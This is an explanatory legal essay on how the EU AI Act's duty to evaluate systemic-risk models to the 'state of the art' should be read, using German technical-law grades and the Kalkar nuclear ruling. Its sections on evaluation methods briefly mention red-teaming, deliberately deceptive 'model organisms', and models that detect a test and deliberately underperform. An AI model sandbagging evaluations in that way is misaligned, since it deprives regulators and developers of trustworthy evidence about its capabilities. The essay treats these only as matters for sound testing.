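# "State of the art" as a legal standard for evaluating AI models

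## Why laws refer to the state of the art instead of fixing a test

European legislators use "state of the art" as a legal standard when they want a technical measure to keep pace with its field. A company subject to this standard must match the advanced level that the field has reached at the time, which the statute usually does not describe. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, extends the standard to the testing of AI models. Article 55(1)(a) requires the companies behind the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not define "the state of the art".

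EU laws commonly leave "state of the art" undefined. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, found the phrase but no standard definition of it in the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation), the 2016 directive on the network security of essential services, and the rules on telecommunications, medical devices, radio equipment and machinery. Lawyers call such a phrase an open legal term, meaning that the legislator deliberately leaves it undefined and authorities and courts decide what it means case by case. German law ranks it as the middle of three grades of strictness, above the rules that most practitioners accept and below the latest findings of science.

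### Which models, and what kind of testing

The duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, like the language models behind chatbots. Its risk is systemic if it comes from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models and could do serious damage across the EU's market or society.

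Nobody can measure that directly in a model, so the Act uses a proxy: it presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers with a decimal point). The Commission can designate further models on other criteria. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class (CSET, 2025).

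A model evaluation tests what such a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest official list of methods. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for meeting Article 55. The cheapest methods to run are question sets and benchmarks. Testers put the same questions to every model and score the answers, often automatically, which makes models easy to compare. Task-based evaluations are closer to real use. Testers give the model tools and a job, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and watch how far it gets.

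In red-teaming, experts try to talk or trick the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, or they retrain it to remove the refusals. In a human uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The difference between their results is an estimate of what the model adds. The Code also lists some rarer methods, including "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study that trait) and proxy tests that stand in for classified material.

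These methods differ widely in the resources they require and in what they can prove. A high score on a biology quiz is weak evidence that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. An uplift study tests this more directly, but it needs volunteers, supervision and time. A legislator who wanted to name the required test would therefore have to choose among methods whose merits specialists still dispute.

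### Three ways to write a technical duty

The simplest technique is to put a number or a procedure in the statute, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Every driver knows the limit in advance, and a police officer with a radar gun can prove a breach in seconds. But the rule is rigid, since the same limit applies on a dry, empty road and in fog. A rule that requires a set level of technology also soon goes out of date, whereas an open term leaves room for improvements. Schmitz gives this as the obvious reason why legislators avoid fixed requirements for technology.

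The AI Act does contain a fixed number, the threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. Like a speed limit, it is predictable, because a provider can estimate the operations before training begins. But a developer who learned to build an equally capable model with less computation would fall below the threshold, and the Commission's power to designate models on other grounds only partly makes up for that.

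A fixed number would work much worse for the evaluation itself. Suppose the Act had barred from the market any model scoring above 60% on a particular test of hacking skill. Models improve, and a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones in one year may no longer do so two years later. The questions would also end up in training data, because the test would be published in the Official Journal, and scores would then measure memory as much as skill. The Code lists keeping test data out of training among the marks of a sound evaluation. It also takes into account that a model may detect a test and deliberately underperform. A provider hoping to stay below the 60% line would have little reason to look hard for such underperformance.

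The second technique is to refer to a named standard in a fixed edition. A rule on motorcycle helmets might require every helmet sold to pass the impact tests in one dated edition of a helmet standard. Engineers then supply the detail that a parliament could not, the manufacturer has a document to work from, and any competent laboratory can check the result. The legislator also keeps control, because a later edition binds nobody until someone amends the law. But when the standards body publishes a better impact test, the law still requires the old one, and a manufacturer who has adopted the new test may have to run both. Dropping the date from the reference solves this problem but lets a committee of engineers change a legal duty by revising its own document.

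An open term goes further and names no document. In medicine, for example, a doctor owes patients treatment that meets the current standard of the profession. No statute lists the right drug for each disease, and when a better treatment becomes established, the duty changes without new legislation. A doctor cannot defend an outdated therapy by pointing out that it was correct when she trained.

A doctor judged by this standard has less advance notice of what it requires. If a treatment goes wrong, she may learn whether she met the standard only from a court, after expert witnesses have contradicted one another. Schmitz describes the same burden in technology law, where the boundary between the grades of technical standard is fluid and a judge or an authority has to enter into disputes among technicians.

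A law that sets a fixed number leaves the public with the risk of change, because it may go on permitting something that has become dangerous. Referring to the state of the art shifts that risk to the regulated company, which has to guess what the standard now requires and is liable if its guess is too low.

The Code combines these techniques. To protect a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), it prescribes encryption with at least 256-bit security. For access to office networks, it names 802.1x, an engineering standard for checking devices before they connect, without specifying an edition. A company may depart from either measure if it achieves the same protective goal by other means. The Code requires model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", without giving a figure or naming a standard.

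The pattern suggests that the drafters set fixed requirements only where engineers had already settled the question. Engineers have an accepted unit for encryption strength but none for the danger of a language model, and according to the Code's recitals, finding the most effective safety methods remains "an evolving challenge".

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) call "state of the art" a dynamic reference and accept that it lets risk management evolve with the technology. They object that neither the Act nor the Code sets out how to determine which measures currently qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should raise what regulators expect.

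### Two other meanings of the phrase

In machine learning, the "state of the art" is the best result so far on a given benchmark, and a new model "achieves state of the art" when it beats the previous record. In Article 55, the phrase describes the quality of the testing rather than the model's performance. A model can be tested well or poorly regardless of its scores.

The two senses of "state of the art" are easy to confuse in one provision of the Code, which lets a provider treat a new model as no riskier than an older one that already counts as safe. One condition is that the new model not outscore the older one by more than a negligible margin on "state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks". Here the term describes the benchmarks rather than the model's performance on them.

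Patent law uses "state of the art" in an older and broader sense. There it means everything already available to the public when an inventor files an application, and examiners compare the invention with it to decide whether the invention is new. Even a forgotten article about a clumsy device is included. The regulatory sense covers only advanced methods, so an obsolete evaluation method could be prior art for a patent examiner and still fall well short of what Article 55 requires.

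Schmitz notes a related defence in product liability, where a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation. Article 55 instead requires the provider to reach the state of the art, so the provider cannot use it to excuse doing less.

### The Code, harmonised standards and the AI Office

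Two kinds of document can partly define an open term without a change to the law. One is a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign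 must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and the European Commission expects it to report how it intends to comply.

The other kind is the harmonised standard, a European technical standard that standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the underlying scheme, which the EU has long used for product safety. The law sets only essential requirements, in deliberately abstract terms. Industry experts then draft voluntary standards that turn those requirements into specific instructions, and authorities presume that a company following them has met the law (a "presumption of conformity"). This is a compromise between the dated standard and the open term, because the company gets a text to follow but may comply in another way, and the experts can revise the text without a new act of parliament.

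CSET says the Code carries the same presumption. That goes further than the Code's own wording, under which adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can use the Code as a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the regulator can still disagree.

The regulator is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers have had to comply with the duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says its enforcement powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures against a risk, and having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

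Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the limit is EUR 600 million. The Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, and it takes account of the provider's commitments under a code of practice when setting the amount. The AI Office holds ongoing talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

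## The three grades of technical duty

Before the AI Office can find that a provider didn't test a model well enough, it has to know how demanding the "state of the art" standard is. German law ranks it above the "generally accepted rules of technology" and below the "state of science and technology". The wording goes back to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a ruling on the licence for a nuclear reactor. The judges gave each standard only a few sentences, and legal scholars have worked out much of what they left open.

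The grades differ in whether most practitioners must accept a method before the law requires it, whether the method must have been proven in practice, whether companies must be able to obtain it, and whether the duty is limited to what engineers can currently build.

### Generally accepted rules of technology

According to the Federal Constitutional Court, where a statute refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, agencies and courts may limit themselves to finding out what most practising technicians think. But a method must also have proven itself in use. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from the German commission for occupational safety in standard-setting, cites a 1996 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court for both conditions. Schmitz traces the formula to building law, where it described the dominant opinion among experts, and notes that an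 accepted method need not be the best one available.

Availability and feasibility are not separate problems at this grade, because if most of a trade already uses a method, then evidently companies can buy it and engineers can build it.

A breach of the accepted rules is fairly easy to prove. An inspector can ask experienced boiler engineers whether a boiler meets them, and a company can do the same before it builds one. But the standard lags behind new technology, as the judges in the Kalkar case pointed out. It also gives an industry some control over its own duty. If most manufacturers decline to fit a better safety valve, that valve stays outside the accepted rules, and each manufacturer can defend the old one by pointing to the others.

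### State of the art

A legislator can avoid this lag by requiring the state of the art. A method can then become obligatory even if most of the trade does not yet use it. According to Schmitz, this moves the legal benchmark to the front of technical development, because general recognition and practical validation alone do not determine whether a method is state of the art.

The ruling is less clear about how much proof a new method still needs. In the English translation, the state of the art "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation", which could mean that an operator has to install an untried device. *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981) reports narrower wording in the German text, where recognition and practical proof "alone" are not sufficient. That wording leaves room for a requirement that somebody has shown the method to work.

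German statutes contain such a requirement. Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, the law on air pollution and noise, defines the state of the art for that Act as "the state of development of advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation" (in the translation Schmitz quotes). This state of development must indicate that a technique is practically suitable for limiting emissions. Anyone applying the definition must give special consideration to comparable processes that have already succeeded in operation. KAN finds nearly the same wording in the German ordinances on hazardous substances and industrial safety.

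The word "advanced" excludes methods that are merely in common use, and "practical suitability" excludes those that merely look promising. The reference to comparable processes means that a filter's years of use in cement works, for example, can count in favour of requiring it in lime kilns.

Marburger writes in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) that a state-of-the-art solution need not have prevailed in practice, but experimental testing must make its practical suitability appear assured. Trials can therefore replace years of ordinary use.

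The method must also be available. Schmitz treats availability as an objective test of whether the market in general offers the method, regardless of a particular company's budget or staff. Similarly, under the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, which KAN quotes, machine builders must use the most effective technical means that are generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, but need not use solutions that are still in development.

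Feasibility therefore limits the duty. The operator must install the best technology that exists, and doing so satisfies the duty even if some danger remains.

A state-of-the-art duty is harder to enforce than one based on accepted rules because, as the Kalkar judges acknowledged, it makes the facts more difficult for courts and agencies to establish and assess. A court has to find out which methods exist, how well each performs, and whether the trials behind the newest one are good enough, whereas under accepted rules it can ask what most engineers do.

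### State of science and technology

The German Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest formula. An authority may license a nuclear plant only if the applicant takes every precaution necessary according to the state of science and technology. Legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer, cited by Marburger and by Benda and colleagues, placed this benchmark at the front of scientific progress. The authority starts with what scientists consider necessary for safety and only then looks at what engineers can supply.

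In its Kalkar ruling, Germany's Constitutional Court held that an operator must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If technology cannot yet provide them, the authority must refuse the licence, so what is feasible today does not limit the duty. Benda and colleagues reproduce this passage from the German text of the ruling, in a lecture by Ernst Benda, then the court's president. The court took the rule from the Federal Administrative Court's 1972 judgment on the nuclear power station at Würgassen.

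KAN describes this grade differently, as "what is technically feasible at the present time", attributing this to the Kalkar ruling. But the ruling's own words, which Benda and colleagues quote, mean the opposite and are the better authority. On KAN's version, an applicant could always obtain a licence by building the safest plant that current technology allows, and the strictest grade would differ little from the state of the art.

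According to Marburger, authorities must consider research from other disciplines as well as engineering, and an outsider's results count in principle as much as the prevailing view. But authorities may disregard conjecture, and a hypothesis qualifies only if scientists have tested it experimentally and it is sufficiently secure against refutation.

He makes this restriction because the strictest formula could otherwise permit more error than the weaker ones, and so perhaps more risk. An untested theory might wrongly imply that a reactor needs a new barrier, or equally that an existing barrier is unnecessary.

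The table sets out the answers for all three grades.

| | Generally accepted rules of technology | State of the art | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must most practitioners accept the method? | Yes | No | No, an outsider's well-tested findings also count |
| Must it have proved itself in practice? | Yes, through use in the field | Only in part: trials or comparable operations must show that it is suitable | No, but experiments must support the science behind it |
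| Must it be available? | Yes, which follows from its wide use | Yes, on the market in general | No |
| Does feasibility limit the duty? | Yes, established methods are enough | Yes, the operator owes the best that exists | No, the authority refuses the licence if nobody can build the precaution |

### The same factory under each grade

An example illustrates the differences. Suppose a factory gives off toxic dust. Almost every similar plant uses a filter that catches 95% of the dust. For two years, one manufacturer has sold a filter that catches 99%, and three plants have run it without trouble. Toxicologists have shown in repeated experiments that even the last 1% makes people living nearby ill, and that only a filter catching 99.9% would protect them, but no engineer knows how to build one.

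Under the generally accepted rules of technology, the filter that removes 95% of the dust is enough, because most engineers in the trade would choose it and long use has proved it. Under the state of the art, the factory must install the filter that removes 99%, even though only three plants have it. The operator then meets this duty even though the remaining dust still makes the neighbours ill.

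Under the "state of science and technology" standard, the factory cannot open until somebody invents the 99.9% filter. The authority must refuse the licence even if the applicant has bought the best equipment available.

The choice of grade determines who bears the consequences when technology is not yet good enough. The neighbours bear them under the state of the art, unless another rule protects them, whereas the applicant loses the project under the state of science and technology.

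If Article 55 of the AI Act uses "state of the art" in the German sense, a provider satisfies the evaluation duty by using the best evaluation methods available, even if those methods cannot establish that its model is safe. The evaluation duty alone would not keep a model off the market just because no good enough test exists. To keep such a model off the market, a legislator would have to write a separate rule or choose the stricter formula.

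### Where cost comes in

The rule on refusing licences needs some limit, because scientists can always describe another conceivable accident. Benda and colleagues cite Lukes, another legal scholar, who objected that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone. On that reading, the formula permits any safety demand, even one that is technically impossible or too expensive for any company.

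The Constitutional Court took its limit from Breuer's "standard of practical reason". An authority may grant the licence if, according to the state of science and technology, damage is "practically excluded". The public must accept the remaining uncertainty, which German lawyers call the residual risk.

Scholars then disagreed about whether practical reason includes cost. Marburger thought it must. Taken literally, the Kalkar ruling limits the duty only by human knowledge. But engineers can improve almost any safety system further if they ignore cost, so the duty would be practically endless.

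Marburger also doubted that measurement alone could separate danger from acceptable risk. The yearly probability of an accident at each plant might be one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million, and no calculation shows at which of these figures danger begins. That requires a value judgement, which in his view has to weigh effort against benefit.

He concluded that cost is irrelevant where a danger is clear, and that safety comes before economy in cases of doubt. In the grey area, the duty ends once an accident is sufficiently unlikely and a further safeguard would cost far more than the added safety justifies.

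Benda and colleagues consider such balancing at least compatible with the constitution, as long as cost does not decide the earlier question of whether scientific knowledge calls for a precaution. They also note that the Kalkar ruling contains no direct statement on cost.

The ruling requires the authority to refuse a licence when a *necessary* precaution is technically impossible. Marburger's argument concerns a different situation, in which engineers can build a precaution but it adds very little safety for a great deal of money. An authority could accept his argument and still refuse a licence to the factory in the example, since its dust demonstrably makes people ill.

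The dispute over the state of the art is about whether its definition should include cost. The guide to the Machinery Directive includes it, requiring that a technical solution be available at a cost that is reasonable given the total cost of that category of machinery and the seriousness of the possible harm. A guard that costs more than the saw it is fitted to might therefore not be state of the art for any maker of such saws.

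Schmitz infers that the state of the art does not depend on what a company can afford, because EU laws on data protection and network security list the cost of implementation or the burden on the operator as a separate consideration. On this view, the expensive guard is part of the state of the art, and the manufacturer can be excused from using it only under another provision, such as a proportionality requirement. A company has less room to argue under a law that requires the state of the art and contains no such provision.

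### How a method moves between grades

The three grades describe levels of proof and acceptance, so the same method can pass through all of them. Schmitz uses a sequence from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, in which a new measure starts as scientific knowledge and becomes state of the art when it reaches the market. As more companies adopt and recognise it, it becomes one of the generally accepted rules of technology. Once it loses that recognition, companies can no longer use it to meet their duty.

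The 99% filter could pass from the strictest grade to the least strict without changing. A laboratory might first show that the principle works. A manufacturer then turns it into a product, three plants buy it, and ten years later nearly every plant has one.

Schmitz says that a technology regularly reaches the state of the art when it is mature enough for the market and its maker launches it. That is a useful rule of thumb, but a launch shows only that the product is for sale. Section 3(6) also requires signs of practical suitability. If a filter is on the market but has no trial results, an operator would have good grounds for not using it until someone has tested it.

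As individual methods move down the grades, a state-of-the-art duty becomes more demanding. If a 99.5% filter reaches the market and proves suitable, the factory that was ahead of its competitors with 99% now falls below the state of the art, although nothing in the factory has changed. The statute determines whether the operator must replace the filter at once, since compliance may be assessed only when the plant is licensed or throughout its operation.

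A method can also stop qualifying suddenly. An encryption method may be standard practice among engineers until a researcher publishes a practical way to break it. A survey the next day would still find most companies using it, but the method would no longer be proven suitable.

### Best available techniques as a floor

EU law on industrial emissions uses a related standard, "best available techniques". Schmitz quotes the 2010 directive's definition, which explains each of the three words.

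"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it has been developed on a scale that allows the relevant industrial sector to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. It may come from another country if the operator has reasonable access to it. "Techniques" include both the equipment and how a company designs, builds, maintains, operates and dismantles a plant, so a better maintenance routine can qualify.

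The German Immission Control Act, which implements this directive in national law, uses both "state of the art" and "best available techniques". The legislator presumably intended the two terms to differ in meaning. Schmitz reports a consensus that the state of the art in this field is at least as demanding as the best available techniques.

By definition, a best available technique is effective, practically suitable and obtainable on viable terms, so it meets the conditions for the state of the art. An operator cannot plausibly argue that the state of the art requires less than a technique its whole sector could afford to use.

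A technique can belong to the state of the art without being a best available technique. The 99% filter may have worked in three plants, and so belong to the state of the art, before its maker can supply it at the scale the whole sector needs. The best available techniques then set the minimum, and the state of the art may be higher.

### When a written standard falls behind

None of these formulas specifies what an engineer should build. Marburger gives the example of a structural engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will hold. The engineer needs to know the thickness of the ceiling, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel reinforcement, and the requirement to comply with the accepted rules does not supply them. Such details usually come from technical standards, which in Germany DIN, the national standards institute, often writes.

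German courts initially assume that a company following a DIN standard satisfies at least the generally accepted rules of technology, but this assumption can be overturned. According to KAN, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, held in 1988 that DIN standards reflect accepted practice and are particularly suitable for determining what prevailing opinion considers necessary for safety. But the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 1996 that a standard does not reflect accepted practice merely because it exists, and in 1998 the Federal Court of Justice held that a DIN standard may also lag behind accepted practice.

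Suppose the written standard for sound insulation between flats requires a wall that reduces noise by 50 decibels, but most builders have for years used a design that achieves 55. A builder who delivers 50 has met the standard but may have missed even the lowest of the three grades. The buyer's expert can prove this by showing what other builders normally do.

A standard can also be too new to belong to the generally accepted rules. Even an excellent method does not qualify until practitioners have used it successfully. KAN cites a 1987 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice allowed critical examination of technical standards in the light of the current state of the art, and considers this especially important where a standard is new and unproven.

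Standards bodies aim higher than accepted practice. Under their procedural rules, committees are to consider all available knowledge about the state of the art, and to revise a standard once a new technology is stable and established on the market. KAN wants every standard to match the state of the art at least on the day of publication, and it warns committees against settling disputes by adopting the lowest common denominator. But courts often examine a standard years later, when one that matched the state of the art at publication may prove only what the accepted rules are, or may have fallen behind those too.

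### Knowledge and tools that few people can reach

At the upper end of the scale, the difficulty is how to treat findings that almost nobody who needs them knows about. Suppose a doctoral thesis, read only by its examiners, reports experiments showing that a common reactor steel becomes brittle sooner than engineers believe. Must an authority take the thesis into account when it licenses a reactor?

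On Marburger's account of the state of science and technology, an outsider's findings can count as much as the majority view, so the author's obscurity is no reason to ignore the thesis. He does not require research to have a minimum number of readers. The operator will object that nobody can act on research that nobody knows about.

The objection has some force even on Marburger's terms. He admits only findings that are sufficiently secure against refutation, and a finding usually becomes secure because other researchers have tried to refute it and failed. Nobody has tested an unread thesis in this way. Once a second laboratory reproduces the result, the authority has much less reason to wait, even if most of the industry disagrees.

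The state of the art raises an equivalent problem when a tool exists but other companies cannot obtain it. Schmitz suggests one could argue that a proprietary tool is not "available" in the strict sense if a single vendor offers it to competitors only on abusive terms. The argument is stronger for a tool that its owner does not sell at all. If an AI company builds an excellent evaluation tool and keeps it secret, the tool does not raise the duty of the company's competitors.

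It is harder to say whether the owner must use its own tool. Schmitz calls the legal test purely objective and looks to what the market offers, so a tool that is not on the market would not count, even for its owner. That would be odd, because the owner could then lawfully test its models with a worse tool than its own. But elsewhere Schmitz ties the minimum to the best technique that the particular operator can obtain. On that reading, the owner would have to use the tool, although its competitors would not.

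### Whether the German grades apply in EU law

A German court cannot settle what an EU regulation means, but Schmitz argues that the three grades described by Germany's Constitutional Court can still be used at EU level. The court described them without tying them to nuclear power, so she considers the test abstract enough for every field of technology. Her subject is IT security, and no EU legislator has adopted her proposal as a general definition.

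The guide to the Machinery Directive supports her. It requires the use of the most effective means on the market and excludes solutions still in development, which closely fits the middle grade.

Other EU texts fit the German grades less well. KAN notes that different parties define the state of the art somewhat differently, including at European level. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules assumes that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". In German terms, that phrase mixes two grades, because the accepted rules of technology require general acknowledgement and the state of the art does not.

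The difference could decide a case under Article 55. Suppose most providers test for a certain danger with a question set, while a few use a better method that outside laboratories have tried successfully and anyone can buy. If the German grades apply, a provider cannot defend the question set by showing that most competitors use it. If the state of the art means what the field generally acknowledges, the provider has a reasonable defence until the better method spreads.

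## What the Kalkar ruling decided about open technical standards

Whichever reading of "state of the art" prevails in EU law, someone other than the legislator will decide what the duty requires in practice. In 1977 a German court objected that a parliament may not leave such an important decision to others. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the objection in its Kalkar ruling of 8 August 1978 and explained why a parliament may write technical duties in open terms.

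### The reactor and the farmer

On 18 December 1972, two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued the first partial licence for a nuclear power station at Kalkar. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), a Chinese translation of the ruling that includes the parties' arguments, the plant was to generate 300 megawatts from a fast breeder, a reactor that produces new fuel as it runs. Its core used mixed uranium and plutonium oxides and was surrounded by uranium-238, which the reactor would gradually turn into plutonium. The state government valued breeders because they hardly depend on scarce natural uranium.

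A farmer who lived a kilometre from the site sued in February 1973 to have the licence revoked. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his claim that October, and he appealed to the state's Higher Administrative Court in Münster. The judges there came to doubt that the statute was constitutional. A German court that considers a federal statute unconstitutional must stay the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court, which they did on 18 August 1977.

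The referral concerned section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959. The section requires a licence for any plant that produces or splits nuclear fuel, but does not mention fast breeders. The conditions for a licence include reliable operators and the precautions necessary according to the state of science and technology.

### Why the Münster court wanted more from parliament

According to the abstract of the referral, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the Münster judges thought section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. They argued that the more a state decision endangers fundamental rights, affects the general public and divides political opinion, the more specific parliament's own instructions have to be.

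They thought fast breeders stood near the top of that scale. The breeders' first load of fuel would require plutonium made in ordinary reactors, so the country would have to extract plutonium from spent fuel and stockpile it instead of burying the spent fuel untreated. It would then have to choose between burying and reprocessing the breeders' own spent fuel. If it buried the fuel, later generations would have to know where it lay, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,390 years. Reprocessing would involve moving large quantities of dangerous material between plants.

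The Münster judges acknowledged that the Act also regulated the storage, transport and disposal of nuclear material, but said those controls would only let officials react to a development that parliament could no longer steer.

This is a serious objection because much of what troubled the court was not technical. Engineers can tell an official whether a cooling system is good enough, but not whether a country should commit itself to guarding plutonium for thousands of years.

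The farmer also objected that Section 7 left the term "necessary" precaution open. It did not specify whether the precaution depended on how likely an accident was or on how bad it would be, and administrative courts had already contradicted one another on this. He argued that officials were therefore deciding how much to protect people's lives when weighed against the interest in electricity.

The state government replied that the same words could not be too vague for one type of reactor if they were precise enough for another, and that more exact wording would not remove the dangers. The reactor company, relying on an opinion by the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl, pointed out that the Münster judges had never described the rules they found missing. The federal government added that parliament lacked the expertise to prescribe reactor safety in detail and could not amend the statute fast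 enough to keep up.

These replies work well for valves and pressure vessels, but less well for the choice of breeder reactors, because parliament could have approved or forbidden those in one sentence without any engineering detail.

### How the Constitutional Court answered

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the Münster court that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, especially where fundamental rights are at stake, and that whether to permit nuclear energy is such a decision. But the Constitutional Court found that parliament had already made this decision in the Atomic Energy Act, which permitted nuclear power, including fast breeders, and set the essential conditions for a licence in section 7. Parliament did not have to declare in the Act that it accepted the breeder's risks, since it bore political responsibility for them anyway.

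The judges still had to decide whether the conditions were precise enough. They held that the necessary precision depends on the subject and on how deeply the rules affect people. Authorities and courts had long worked with undefined terms such as "reliability". In technical safety, legislators also have to deal with knowledge that keeps changing.

When the legislator leaves a term open, authorities and courts give it its content and so make up for what the court called the "regulatory deficit". The judges thought the alternatives were worse, although the phrase sounds critical.

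Section 7 of the Act of 1959 allows the protection of life and health to improve with knowledge without a change in the Act's wording. If seismologists find that a region could suffer stronger earthquakes than previously thought, the authority has to apply that finding to the next application. If the Act had instead required every reactor building to withstand an earthquake of a fixed strength, an applicant could still have demanded a licence for a building designed only for that strength until parliament amended the Act.

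The court called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety. People therefore have to tolerate some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament's only alternatives are unworkable rules or no rules.

The argument depends on the premise that the law has to keep pace with a changing field. In its 2021 order on climate protection, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to treat dynamic protection as a reason against legislating. The task there was to make new developments possible, which required parliament itself to act. An open term is therefore easier to defend for a reactor's cooling system than for the decision whether to have breeder reactors.

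The Kalkar ruling also concerned the strictest of the three grades. The judges derived the authority's duty to ensure "the best possible protection" from the statute's reference to science and technology. A state-of-the-art duty is dynamic too, but it is limited to what engineers can currently build, so this part of the reasoning applies to it only in a weaker form.

### How much risk the public must accept

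The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished residual damage from residual risk. The Act does not allow an authority to accept that a plant will cause some harm, but it does allow a licence where nobody can exclude future harm with absolute certainty, and the public must accept that residual risk. The court reasoned that a parliament that insisted on certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and might have to forbid every use of technology that needs state approval.

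The acceptable probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it must be. Parliament did not have to set a figure and could leave the assessment to the executive.

A figure of one in a million per year of a reactor's operation did become common. According to Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, specialists treated the worst imaginable accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, as residual risk because they put its likelihood below that figure. For a country running 20 reactors for 40 years, that means a chance of less than one in 1,250 of such an accident.

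German regulators revised this estimate after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, accepting that a meltdown with a failed containment was more likely than they had assumed. They then allowed operators to release some radioactivity in a controlled way if this would stop the containment from exploding.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the same problem for terrorism. In a case about a store for spent fuel at Brunsbüttel, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) set aside the lower court's judgment. According to Winter, the court held that a terrorist attack on a nuclear plant is not residual risk, so the authority must require precautions against it.

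But the Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) allowed an authority to treat a deliberate air crash as residual risk for parts of a decommissioned plant that held only low- to medium-level radioactive material. That fits the sliding scale in the Kalkar ruling, since a crash there would presumably do less harm than a crash into a running reactor.

The classification affects when people who live nearby can sue. They can sue if the authority neglects a necessary precaution but, as Winter explains, not to demand measures that would only reduce the residual risk further, because they are legally expected to tolerate that risk.

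### Parliament's duty to look again

The constitutional judges avoided ruling on the future the Münster court feared. The Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and parliament would not decide on large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. Nobody could yet tell whether they would prove useful or harmful. The judges held that in such uncertainty, courts have no legal criteria for replacing the politicians' forecast with their own.

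The Constitutional Court added that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine its decision if unforeseen developments call the basis of a statute into question. The vote of 1959 therefore does not settle the matter for good, which partly answers the Münster court. But the duty is hard to enforce, because under the Constitutional Court's wording parliament has to act again once the responsible political bodies themselves judge the dangers to be probable. The farmer had also argued that a review after the prototype was built would come too late, since the prototype was the first step towards more breeder reactors.

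Politicians did reconsider the Kalkar reactor. The agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag (1978), the federal parliament, shows a debate on it four months after the ruling, together with a motion from the two governing parties for a commission of inquiry. The inquiry began in 1979 and compared nuclear power with and without breeder reactors and reprocessing. Its recommendation to postpone the choice was followed. The company finished the reactor, but it never operated because the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had by then turned against plutonium technology, refused the operating licence.

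Parliament later revisited nuclear power as a whole, voting for a phase-out in 2002, giving the plants more time in 2010 and reversing that extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011. However, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) found the 2011 law unreasonable in one respect, because it prevented two companies from using up large parts of the electricity volumes that parliament had allotted them in 2002.

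### Who fills the gap: the Wyhl judgment

The Kalkar ruling left authorities and courts to make up for the regulatory deficit but did not divide the work between them. If an authority believes one group of experts and a judge finds another more convincing, it must be clear whose decision is final.

The Federal Administrative Court settled this in 1985 in a case about a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl. The administrative court in Freiburg had wanted a concrete mantle around the pressure vessel in case the vessel burst. Winter recounts that the higher courts overruled it for exaggerating the safety requirements.

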